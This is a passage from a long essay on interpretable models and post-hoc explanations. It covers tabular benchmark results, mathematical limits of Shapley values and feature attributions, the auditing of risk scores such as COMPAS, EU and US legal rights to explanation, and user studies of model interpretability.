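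Other comparisons also favor GAMs, although the methods' developers produced several of them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that includes EBM. EBM and XGBoost had AUCs of 0.928 and 0.927 on census income data and tied at 0.981 on card fraud. On heart disease, EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851, but logistic regression reached 0.895. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) report that their additive neural network beat other methods in most cases. They could also require its curves to be smooth or to move in only one direction, as insurers often want.

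Pretrained tabular networks have since become much stronger competitors. Developers train such a network once, often on artificial tables. A user then gives it the labeled rows of a new table, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't", but recent benchmarks contradict this as a general claim about tabular data.

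The main one is a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) launched in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reprint the standings of 99 methods from around the end of October 2026. These are four of them:

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
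| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | GAM with pairwise terms | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

The last three entries show each method at its strongest, combining several tuned models. A single EBM is easier to read, but with default settings its improvability is slightly worse, at 22.2 percent.

Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another, but not by how much. They imply that EBM would lose to CatBoost on about 70 percent of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98 percent. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines improvability as how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, averaged over the datasets. By a rough conversion from improvability, EBM's error is about 5 percent higher than CatBoost's and 20 percent higher than Kumo-Tabular's. If error means 1 minus AUC, a 20 percent difference could be an AUC of 0.88 instead of 0.90.

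Pretrained networks still lead. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported standings for 109 entries, with a newer version of the pretrained network LimiX-2 in first place and Kumo-Tabular 27 points behind. The advantage extends to lending, where outcomes are noisy. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the pretrained network TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

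Rudin still has several replies. She claims that sparse GAMs and optimized sparse trees are enough for most noisy problems, but the TabArena standings include no optimized sparse trees, rule lists or scoring systems. Erickson and colleagues also left out datasets that raise obvious ethical concerns, so the benchmark may be missing some of the decisions she cares about most. An average over 51 datasets can hide problems so noisy that every method does equally well, as in New York. Because the datasets are fixed, the leaderboard also cannot measure what a team would gain by showing experts a readable model and correcting the data.

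The benchmark also draws its training and test cases at random from the same source. A network that learned a hospital's quirks would score higher for it, just as the COVID-19 networks did well until they were used at new hospitals. The pretrained networks' lead may still be real, but a hospital or lender would have to test whether it holds up on its own future cases.

### Language and images

No sparse or additive model can translate a contract, write a program or answer questions about a document, as large language models do. This is consistent with Rudin's argument, which she limits to noisy problems with tabular data. She grants that complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and in those fields her alternative is a deep network with an explanation built into its design. People who need a language model today usually have to choose between explaining a black box and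 leaving it unexplained.

### Ownership, cost and validation

Even if an equally accurate interpretable model exists, an organization may be unable to switch to it. A court that licenses a risk score does not own the formula, and the company that owns it has little reason to publish it. Rudin regards this as the main obstacle. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but she sees no clear way to make money from a three-rule list that anybody can copy.

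Companies can also say that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that a score people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measured creditworthiness properly, people could raise it only by becoming more creditworthy.

Another barrier is that interpretable models can take more computation and more knowledge of the field to build, and Rudin concedes that many organizations have no analysts with the right training. She thinks the effort is worth it for high-stakes decisions, because an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Her argument is more convincing for a national court system than for a small clinic that buys its software.

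Past validation can also favor the existing model. If a hospital has spent years checking a black box against its patients' outcomes, it has evidence about that model's errors. A new model with the same accuracy on old records may make different errors, so the hospital would have to repeat much of that checking. This is a reason to replace the model gradually, perhaps by running both for a while, but it doesn't justify choosing a black box for a new task.

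Rudin proposes new rules to address the commercial obstacle. The stronger of her two proposals would prohibit a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well, and selling the black box anyway could count as a form of false advertising. Instead of license fees, a developer could receive a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. She expects such work to appeal to academics and charitable foundations, but warns that applying the prohibition too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful applications.

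The recent benchmarks make this proposal harder to apply. If "equally well" means no measurable difference, a vendor could avoid the prohibition by using a slightly more accurate pretrained network. If it allows a margin, a regulator has to decide how much accuracy can be lost for each kind of decision. Her weaker proposal, a duty to report the accuracy of interpretable methods, avoids this problem and would give regulators the figures they need to set a margin.

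## How much can an explanation reveal about a complex model?

People who use a network for images or text can rarely replace it with an interpretable one, so they depend on explanations to understand it. Several groups have studied mathematically how much those explanations can reveal. One result connects Shapley values to generalized additive models (GAMs), which the two sides of the debate usually treat as rivals. Other results show limits on what can be learned from an explanation of a complex model.

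### Shapley values and the parts of a prediction

Bordt and von Luxburg start by dividing a prediction into the separate effect of each feature and the interactions among features. A feature's separate effect is the change in the expected score when that feature alone becomes known. The interaction between two features is their joint effect minus their two separate effects.

For the loan applicant with both marks, the expected scores from the Shapley calculation give these parts:

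- average score: 3.5
- late payment: 5.5 − 3.5 = 2
- high debt: 6 − 3.5 = 2.5
- interaction: 9 − 3.5 − 2 − 2.5 = 1

A feature's Shapley value is its separate effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to, so it gets half of each pairwise interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. The late payment therefore gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and the debt gets 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, the same values that averaging over the orders of arrival gives.

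Bordt and von Luxburg also define n-Shapley values, which list interactions of up to n features separately and divide only the larger ones. With n = 1, these are the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, the loan applicant's explanation lists 2, 2.5 and the interaction of 1, so nothing is hidden. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values exactly recover the terms of any GAM whose interactions involve at most n features. Ordinary Shapley values therefore recover a GAM without interactions. When they trained such a GAM and explained it with KernelSHAP, the values for one feature fell almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

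This result holds for the interventional value function, and for the conditional one if the features are independent. Without independence, the conditional version can find an interaction that isn't in the formula. For example, if the score is 10·x1 and x2 always equals x1, then when both are 1, the conditional version finds a separate effect of 5 for each feature and an interaction of −5. Half of the −5 goes to each feature, which leaves both with 2.5.

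### What Shapley values hide

Models that work differently can have the same Shapley values. Suppose another lender uses the formula 5·x1 + 6·x2 − 2, which has no interaction, for the same population. As before, an applicant with both marks scores 9, the average is 3.5, and the Shapley values are 2.5 and 3. But clearing the late payment would lower the score by 5 points under this formula, compared with 6 under the original. An applicant who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which formula the lender used.

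An interaction can also cancel a feature's separate effect. In the two-feature example of Létoffé and colleagues, x1 guaranteed the output but had a Shapley value of zero, because its half of the −0.5 interaction cancelled its separate effect of 0.25. Listing the interaction separately would have shown that x1 mattered.

The loss is greatest when a model consists mainly of interactions among many features. Bordt and von Luxburg use a checkerboard function, whose output switches between 0 and 1 whenever any feature crosses into the next square. Suppose it has eight features and an even number of squares along each side. Knowing seven of the features doesn't help predict the output, so everything beyond the average of 0.5 is a single eight-way interaction. At a point where the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of only 0.5/8 = 0.0625, even though moving any one feature into the next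 square would change the output to 0.

Listing all the interactions would avoid this problem, but a model with 20 features can have more than a million of them. They are also hard to estimate. Using up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way checkerboard interaction precisely, but could only detect that a seven-way one existed. With too few samples, their program's output included smaller interactions that did not exist.

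### Interactions in trained models

How much this matters in practice depends on how many interactions trained models contain. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four types of classifier on four small datasets. GAMs without interactions did fairly well, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, relied heavily on large interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. A model can therefore contain far more interactions than accuracy requires. Such a model is not necessarily hard to explain by other means, since a nearest-neighbor prediction can be explained by showing the user the similar cases.

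Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prove that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a model only if none of the candidate models has interactions. They suggest a practical check: train a GAM without interactions on the same data and see whether it matches the black box. They ran this check on three tasks:

| Task and measure | Neural network | GAM without interactions | GAM with interactions |
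|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, normalized squared error | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Tree species, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

In the bike data, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, which a GAM without interactions cannot represent. For the birds, the simplest GAM scored each patch of a photograph separately and added up the scores. Even a GAM that could combine nine neighboring patches was far less accurate than the network. Enouen and Liu take this as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies what the network does, although they acknowledge a better GAM might narrow the gap.

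Passing the check is not conclusive either. Two equally accurate models can compute different things, so it is safer to train the GAM on the black box's predictions. Correlated features cause another problem because Enouen and Liu use the conditional value function. The score 10·x1 would pass their check perfectly, but its conditional Shapley values give half the credit to a correlated feature that the score never uses.

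Language models may be easier to explain than the bird network. *SPEX*, an earlier method for finding interactions among the words of a text, relies on evidence that few possible interactions have much effect and that the strong ones involve few words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when several words interact strongly, some smaller groups of those words usually do too. Their program hides random sets of words, runs the language model on each altered text, and trains boosted trees to predict the model's output based on which words are visible. It then extracts the most important interactions from the trees.

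On four datasets of text and captioned images, these explanations predicted the models' outputs on altered inputs about 15 to 25 percent better than explanations that gave each word or image patch a single weight. In the two tasks where Butler and colleagues examined the number of terms, about 200 were enough. That is far fewer than the possible interactions in a movie review of 256 to 512 words, but still a lot for a person to read. The terms also describe only the effect of hiding words in that one review, so another review needs its own explanation.

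### Does an explanation rule anything out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person can infer about the rest of a model from an explanation of one prediction. They begin with the set of functions the model could be, given what the person already knows. Seeing the prediction rules out functions that would have predicted something else, and seeing the explanation then rules out those that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex.

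Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. To calculate it, one labels random inputs +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, finds the function in the set that fits the labels best, and averages that fit over many repetitions. A set that can fit any labels has high complexity, while a set with only one function has zero complexity. By this definition, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful.

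The loan example shows how an explanation can reduce the possibilities. Suppose someone knows that the model gives a score to each of the four combinations of marks, and that the applicant with both scores 9. The other three scores could be anything. The Shapley values of 2.5 and 3 imply that the average is 3.5, so the other three scores must add up to 5. They also imply that high debt alone scores one point more than a late payment alone. If a late payment alone scores t, the remaining possibilities are:

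| Applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Late payment only | t |
| High debt only | t + 1 |
| Neither | 4 − 2t |

The original formula has t = 2, and the formula without an interaction has t = 3. The explanation reduces three unknown numbers to one. But with 20 yes-or-no features, the Shapley values would give only 20 equations for more than a million unknown scores.

For features that can take any value, such as exact incomes, Günther and colleagues prove that many explanations reveal nothing if the model could be complex enough. They also consider anchors. An anchor combines a rule, such as "income above £40,000 and no late payments", with the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision.

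| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives, as in a plain saliency map | any differentiable function | a function whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
| SHAP, interventional version | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
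| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |

Even when a function's slopes are limited, its derivative at one point can be almost useless for predicting where the function goes next. For example, x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from the line y = x by more than 0.001, but its derivative ranges from −9 to 11.

An applicant's Shapley values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant, so SHAP is less safe than its averaging over many inputs suggests. Randomly chosen people almost never share an exact income or any other continuous value. A deep enough tree can give people who share no values with the applicant any scores at all and still produce the required Shapley values.

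The same is true of GAMs whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, although Shapley values recover such GAMs exactly. The two results are compatible because an explanation gives the height of each curve only at one applicant's values, and a curve that can jump anywhere could have any height at other values.

Two kinds of explanation are informative even when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. An anchor without exceptions is a rule that guarantees the same decision for everyone it covers. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that every closer input gets the same decision as the original. But the programs people use generally search for a nearby counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

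The paper's first title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, overstates what the theorems prove. Any fixed limit on a tree's depth makes SHAP informative, even a limit of 1,000 tests per path, and a tree that deep is not simple. The amount of information may then be negligible, however, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not measure it.

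An uninformative explanation can also be useful to the person who receives it. An applicant who learns that the bank would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000 knows the model's decision for one other input. Random test inputs almost never include that exact point, so knowing the decision there does not reduce the complexity of a large set of functions, but it may be all the applicant wanted to know.

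### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study two such practical questions: whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the prediction, and whether changing it slightly would have any effect. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. The methods satisfy the efficiency axiom, and when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, they give each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the actual input.

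A model with one feature, x, shows the problem. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and someone has x = 8. Compare these two models:

- Model A's score equals x.
- Model B's score rises in a straight line from −4 at x = 0 to 10 at x = 6, then falls in a straight line to 6 at x = 10.

Models A and B both give this person a score of 8 and have an average score of 5, so the Shapley value of x is 3 for both. But a slightly higher x would raise the score under model A and lower it under model B, so the person cannot tell from the Shapley value which way to change x.

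Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in any rich enough model class, including reasonably large neural networks. Any way of reading the attributions has a worst-case chance of being correct for models in which the score rises, and another for models in which it falls. These two chances can't add up to more than 1, a total that tossing a coin already achieves (0.5 + 0.5).

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, because a defender might object that worst cases are rare. At x = 1, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time for a range of baselines.

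They also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and compared the effect with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Derivatives and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image tests are less relevant to practice because they changed single pixels, whereas a developer usually wants to know about a larger object, such as a hospital's tag.

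The success of derivatives does not contradict Günther and colleagues. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a derivative correctly shows the effect of a small enough change, but for an arbitrary function, that change may be too small to matter.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who made this mistake in practice, taking a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. Their theorem implies that this conclusion is not guaranteed to be more reliable than a guess.

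Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. For a yes-or-no feature such as a late payment, the lender can run the model again with the other value. For a feature with many possible values, the lender can try several at random. If there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, they can calculate how many runs are needed. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5 percent change in ten pixels moves the output by more than 1 percent, with at least a 90 percent chance of detecting such an effect and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Knowing the limit would not make SHAP reliable, because the pairs of models on which it fails can obey the same limit.

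### Are explanations useful only where nobody needs them?

Critics of post-hoc explanation can argue from these theorems that when a model has no interactions, Shapley values describe it fully but are unnecessary, because its owner could plot each feature's curve instead. Enouen and Liu make a similar point about the bike data, where a GAM with interactions was as accurate as the network. They think it is better to train an interpretable model in such cases.

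The conclusion is too broad, because a model can be regular enough for explanations to be informative and still be impossible to read. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that accurate image classifiers can have slopes that change gradually. Derivatives are informative about such a classifier, even though nobody can follow its millions of weights. In practice, it is hard to establish that a particular network is this regular.

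Defenders can also object that the theorems assume very little about the model and consider only one explanation at a time. The first objection is stronger. Günther and colleagues say their negative results hold for any number of explanations, since a model whose output can jump anywhere can also jump between the points a user has checked. More explanations help only if the user has some reason to think the model behaves similarly between those points.

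A developer could supply that reason by guaranteeing that, within a certain distance of the input, the explanation changes no faster than a certain rate. Günther and colleagues prove that derivatives with this guarantee are informative for every differentiable function with limited slopes, whereas derivatives alone are not. The guarantee works like the error bound on the loan surrogate. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations are suitable for regulation or other high-risk uses without such guarantees.

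The defenders' other option is to query the model directly. This has already worked in debugging, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag onto a picture of a car. Bordt and colleagues support this approach by urging researchers to say which specific question a method answers, and they doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust. But somebody has to think of the question first, which the doctors who read the pneumonia model's curves did not have to do.

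## Can outsiders rely on explanations to audit a model?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) accept post-hoc explanations between people who share a goal, but consider them pointless or even harmful between adversaries. They call debugging a cooperative context, since developers gain nothing from a misleading explanation of their own model. A disputed loan refusal is an adversarial context. The bank might benefit from misleading the rejected applicant, who could use an honest explanation to challenge the decision.

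Defenders can reply that outsiders have to audit the models companies already use. A regulator or journalist usually can't make a company redesign its model or publish it. Post-hoc methods require neither, and some audits don't need the company's permission.

### Auditing a model from its scores

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, audited four risk scores without running the models that produced them. They needed only past records with people's features, their scores and what happened to them later. The audit has three steps:

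1. Train a GAM to imitate the scores.
2. Train a second GAM on the same people and features to predict the actual outcomes.
3. Subtract the second model's curves from the first's. A positive difference means that the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify.

They first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for signs of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 records, the imitation model recovered these weights and gave the other features a weight of zero.

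A harder test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The records had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The imitation gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex, even though the unused features helped the second GAM predict outcomes. The imitation therefore avoided the error Rudin warns about, in which a surrogate relies on race when the model does not.

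It is harder to rule out for COMPAS. On the Broward County records, the two GAMs estimated similar effects for prior offenses. But the GAM trained to imitate COMPAS assigned more risk to black defendants and to women, and less to white defendants, than the rearrest data justified. However, no imitation matched the real scores closely. Even a random forest was typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale.

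Tan and colleagues suspected that the records lacked some of the inputs to COMPAS, and devised a test. If a score uses a missing feature that also helps predict the outcome, both GAMs should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was a little over 0.1 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Adding 3,000 defendants barely improved the imitation, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem.

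This weakens the finding about race. The GAMs fit age as a curve, so they avoid the broad age brackets that Rudin and colleagues criticized in ProPublica's analysis. But if the missing questionnaire items correlate with race, their effect could still appear in the imitation as an effect of race. In the loan-risk example, an auditor whose records showed applicants' neighborhoods but not their debts might conclude that the lender penalizes certain neighborhoods.

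The fourth audit covered loans from 2007 to 2011 at Lending Club, an online lender. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than it did later. The lender's score reflected this only weakly, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update it. They had not set out to look for this, and they see the ability to find unexpected differences as the method's main advantage over audits that test one or two features chosen in advance. However, each difference it finds can have several causes and needs further testing.

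### When the company chooses the explanation

Tan and colleagues did their own analysis, but a rejected applicant usually receives an explanation the company produced. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the company can choose among many plausible ones. The method, settings and comparison group it chooses all affect the explanation.

In a test of four attribution methods on one person's result from a model that predicts income, one version of SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a typical black box had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could choose an explanation that mentions income and leave out one that mentions age.

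The comparison group matters just as much. For the loan applicant with both a late payment and high debt, SHAP attributes the whole difference in the model's output to the late payment if it compares the applicant with someone who has only high debt, and to the debt if it compares the applicant with someone who has only a late payment. Both explanations are correct, and the lender can send whichever it prefers.

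The company also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

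Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position. They then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and plain derivatives:

- For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
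- For a network that sorts news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs, which means about one word or fewer in the same position.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two derivative-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses about resolving conflicts between explanations, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

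Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A developer can run several and investigate the differences, but an applicant who receives only one explanation will not know that another method would have given a different answer.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. That may help a developer, but outsiders would have poor evidence that the explanations are faithful if the company had trained its model to produce that agreement. Researchers have also shown that companies can deliberately manipulate explanations.

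### Checking explanations against decisions

Applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they received to check whether they match. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many they would need. The paper treats a local explanation as a simple rule and the region where it should hold, such as "the bank refuses people with incomes and debts close to yours". The rule is acceptable if it differs from the company's actual decision for no more than a chosen share of the people in that region. The auditor must estimate how many of the company's explanations fail this standard.

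To check a rule, the auditor needs to see decisions about other people in the region it covers. If each region covers one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten people per region. If each covers one in a million, most regions in the sample will contain only the person who received the explanation, and the auditor can't tell whether the company made up the rule.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this problem is unavoidable. If the smallest region covers a share λ of the population, the number of records an auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ. With far fewer records, any auditing procedure will misjudge some combination of model and explanations at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of records proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

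Regions can shrink very quickly as features are added. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than

3^(1 − d)

of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is one person in 1.16 billion.

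This result limits what consumer groups can do with the letters their members receive. It applies less to an auditor who can submit as many invented applicants as necessary within one region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that rules covering large groups can still be audited when there are few features. Their definition does not cover SHAP, because a Shapley value does not come with a region or a rule that predicts anyone else's decision. An auditor with access to the model can recompute the value, but cannot test it against other applicants' decisions in this way.

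### Legal duties to explain

When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, it was unclear whether European law gave people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them this right for significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had rated her not creditworthy.

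The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The company must make it concise and easy to understand, so sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" partly resolve Rudin's complaint that it was unclear whether the law requires explanations to be accurate. Enforcing that requirement is harder. The Austrian court had asked whether the woman must be able to verify the explanation herself, and the Court's answer does not guarantee that she can. But a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. The explanation in this case plainly contradicted the refusal,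 whereas someone who received a false but believable explanation might have no reason to complain.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The current text of *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Since the GDPR right concerns fully automated decisions, Article 86 may matter most when an official or loan officer makes the final decision using a model's output.

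*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu gives August 2, 2026, as the general start date, and Article 86 is not in the chapter that lawmakers postponed. But the 2026 amendment delayed the rules for classifying the listed uses as high-risk until December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm Cobalt includes credit assessment among those uses. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it is doubtful whether a rejected borrower can rely on it before the classification rules apply.

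In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, the consumer organization BEUC (2026) wants official guidelines for Article 86 of the EU AI Act based on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. It thinks an explanation should help people recognize violations of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so they can file a complaint.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse-action notice or tell them they can request the reasons. Regulation B, the federal rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't just state that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

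### Would SHAP values satisfy these duties?

SHAP fits the American notices fairly well. Under the commentary on Regulation B, lenders can choose the reasons in several ways, such as finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If a credit score simply adds up points, those differences are the interventional Shapley values. SHAP extends the calculation to models with interactions, where the ranking depends more on the lender's choices.

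A notice that meets the rule can still be a poor guide to what to change. For example, it could list a late payment even when clearing the payment would not change the decision.

Shapley values alone probably don't meet the European standard. They describe how a prediction differs from an average, not the procedure that produced it, and few applicants would understand them without help. The Court's suggestion is closer to a counterfactual explanation. If the lender's cutoff is 5, the applicant learns more from "clearing either mark would have changed the decision" than from "late payment 2.5, high debt 3". But the lender can still choose which counterfactuals to mention. Neither kind of explanation would reveal most of the violations that concern BEUC, because neither would show whether anyone had validated the model or supervised its use.

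### Other ways to examine a model

Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner has to query the model to check a company's explanations, and that an examiner with that access no longer needs the explanations. A regulator could run the model on a dataset of its own and compare refusal or error rates between groups. Bordt and colleagues leave open how many legal questions such tests can settle.

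Direct tests can find only what somebody thought to test for, so an auditor may still want a method like distill-and-compare to find unexpected patterns. This is compatible with Bordt and colleagues' position, since they grant that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods and object mainly to letting the company design and run them. But a rejected applicant usually cannot query the model, and so still depends on the company or a regulator.

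With access to the source code and training data, an examiner could also retrain the model and check that the company computed its explanations properly. That would expose outright falsehoods but not show which of several reasonable explanations is correct. These checks also take time and expertise that many regulators lack. Secrecy is less of an obstacle in Europe, where data protection authorities can already demand the information they need from companies.

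A company could instead publish a stability guarantee like the one Günther and colleagues studied, which limits how much explanations can differ between similar applicants. In a dispute, the company would have a stake in the outcome, so someone with access to the model would have to verify the guarantee. It is at least precise enough to be disproved by a single pair of similar applicants whose explanations differ by more than the limit.

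The remaining option is to require an interpretable model. Bordt and colleagues think this is the only solution if society is unwilling to leave the company any discretion. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in adversarial settings. A company could still choose among equally accurate models. On the Broward County records, for example, one GAM showed a strong effect of race and another showed almost none. But an applicant could recalculate the score with the published formula and prove it if the company had misapplied the formula.

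Outsiders also cannot tell from a published formula alone whether a model discriminates. Tan and colleagues warn that removing race from a model can make bias harder to detect, because the effect of race spreads across correlated features such as income and education. A regulator would still need to compare how the model treats different groups, which requires data on race.

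## Do explanations or simple models help people more?

Neither an accurate explanation nor a readable formula is much use to someone who misreads it. Rudin expects people to catch mistakes more easily in a model they can read. Hatherley and colleagues expect explanations to help doctors judge how much weight to give a prediction. Researchers have tested such claims, and the results depend heavily on what they measured. A person may be able to predict a model's output and still miss its errors, follow it when it is wrong, or feel too confident in the decision.

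Three studies compared interpretable models directly with post-hoc explanations. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) gave data scientists either a GAM or a black box explained with SHAP. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested people who work in education and real estate, and *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) tested members of the French public. Other experiments made narrower comparisons, such as between a visible formula and a hidden one, or between an explanation and none.

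### Predicting the model's output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on readable models. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. In the first, 1,250 people estimated prices, most of them with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

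People guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature formula came closest, as advocates of simple models would expect. But those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even the people who saw no weights.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, also found that people were less accurate with more complex models, as measured by the number of operations. They asked 1,000 people to run models by hand or to work out how a small change in the input would affect a prediction. All the models were of types that researchers usually consider interpretable, which supports Lipton's view that a model's type is a poor guide to whether a person can work through it.

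Neither of these studies tested a post-hoc explanation. Bell and colleagues tested one in two surveys of 168 people each. One survey used models that predict which students will fail, and the other, which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP values. On average, participants were not significantly better at anticipating the interpretable models' predictions than the black boxes'. They did best with the plain random forest in the school survey, and with the random forest plus SHAP in the housing survey.

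This result is weaker evidence for black boxes than it seems, because all the participants received an overview of how important each feature was to the model. Even the plain random forest therefore came with a global explanation. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two kinds of model are equally easy to predict.

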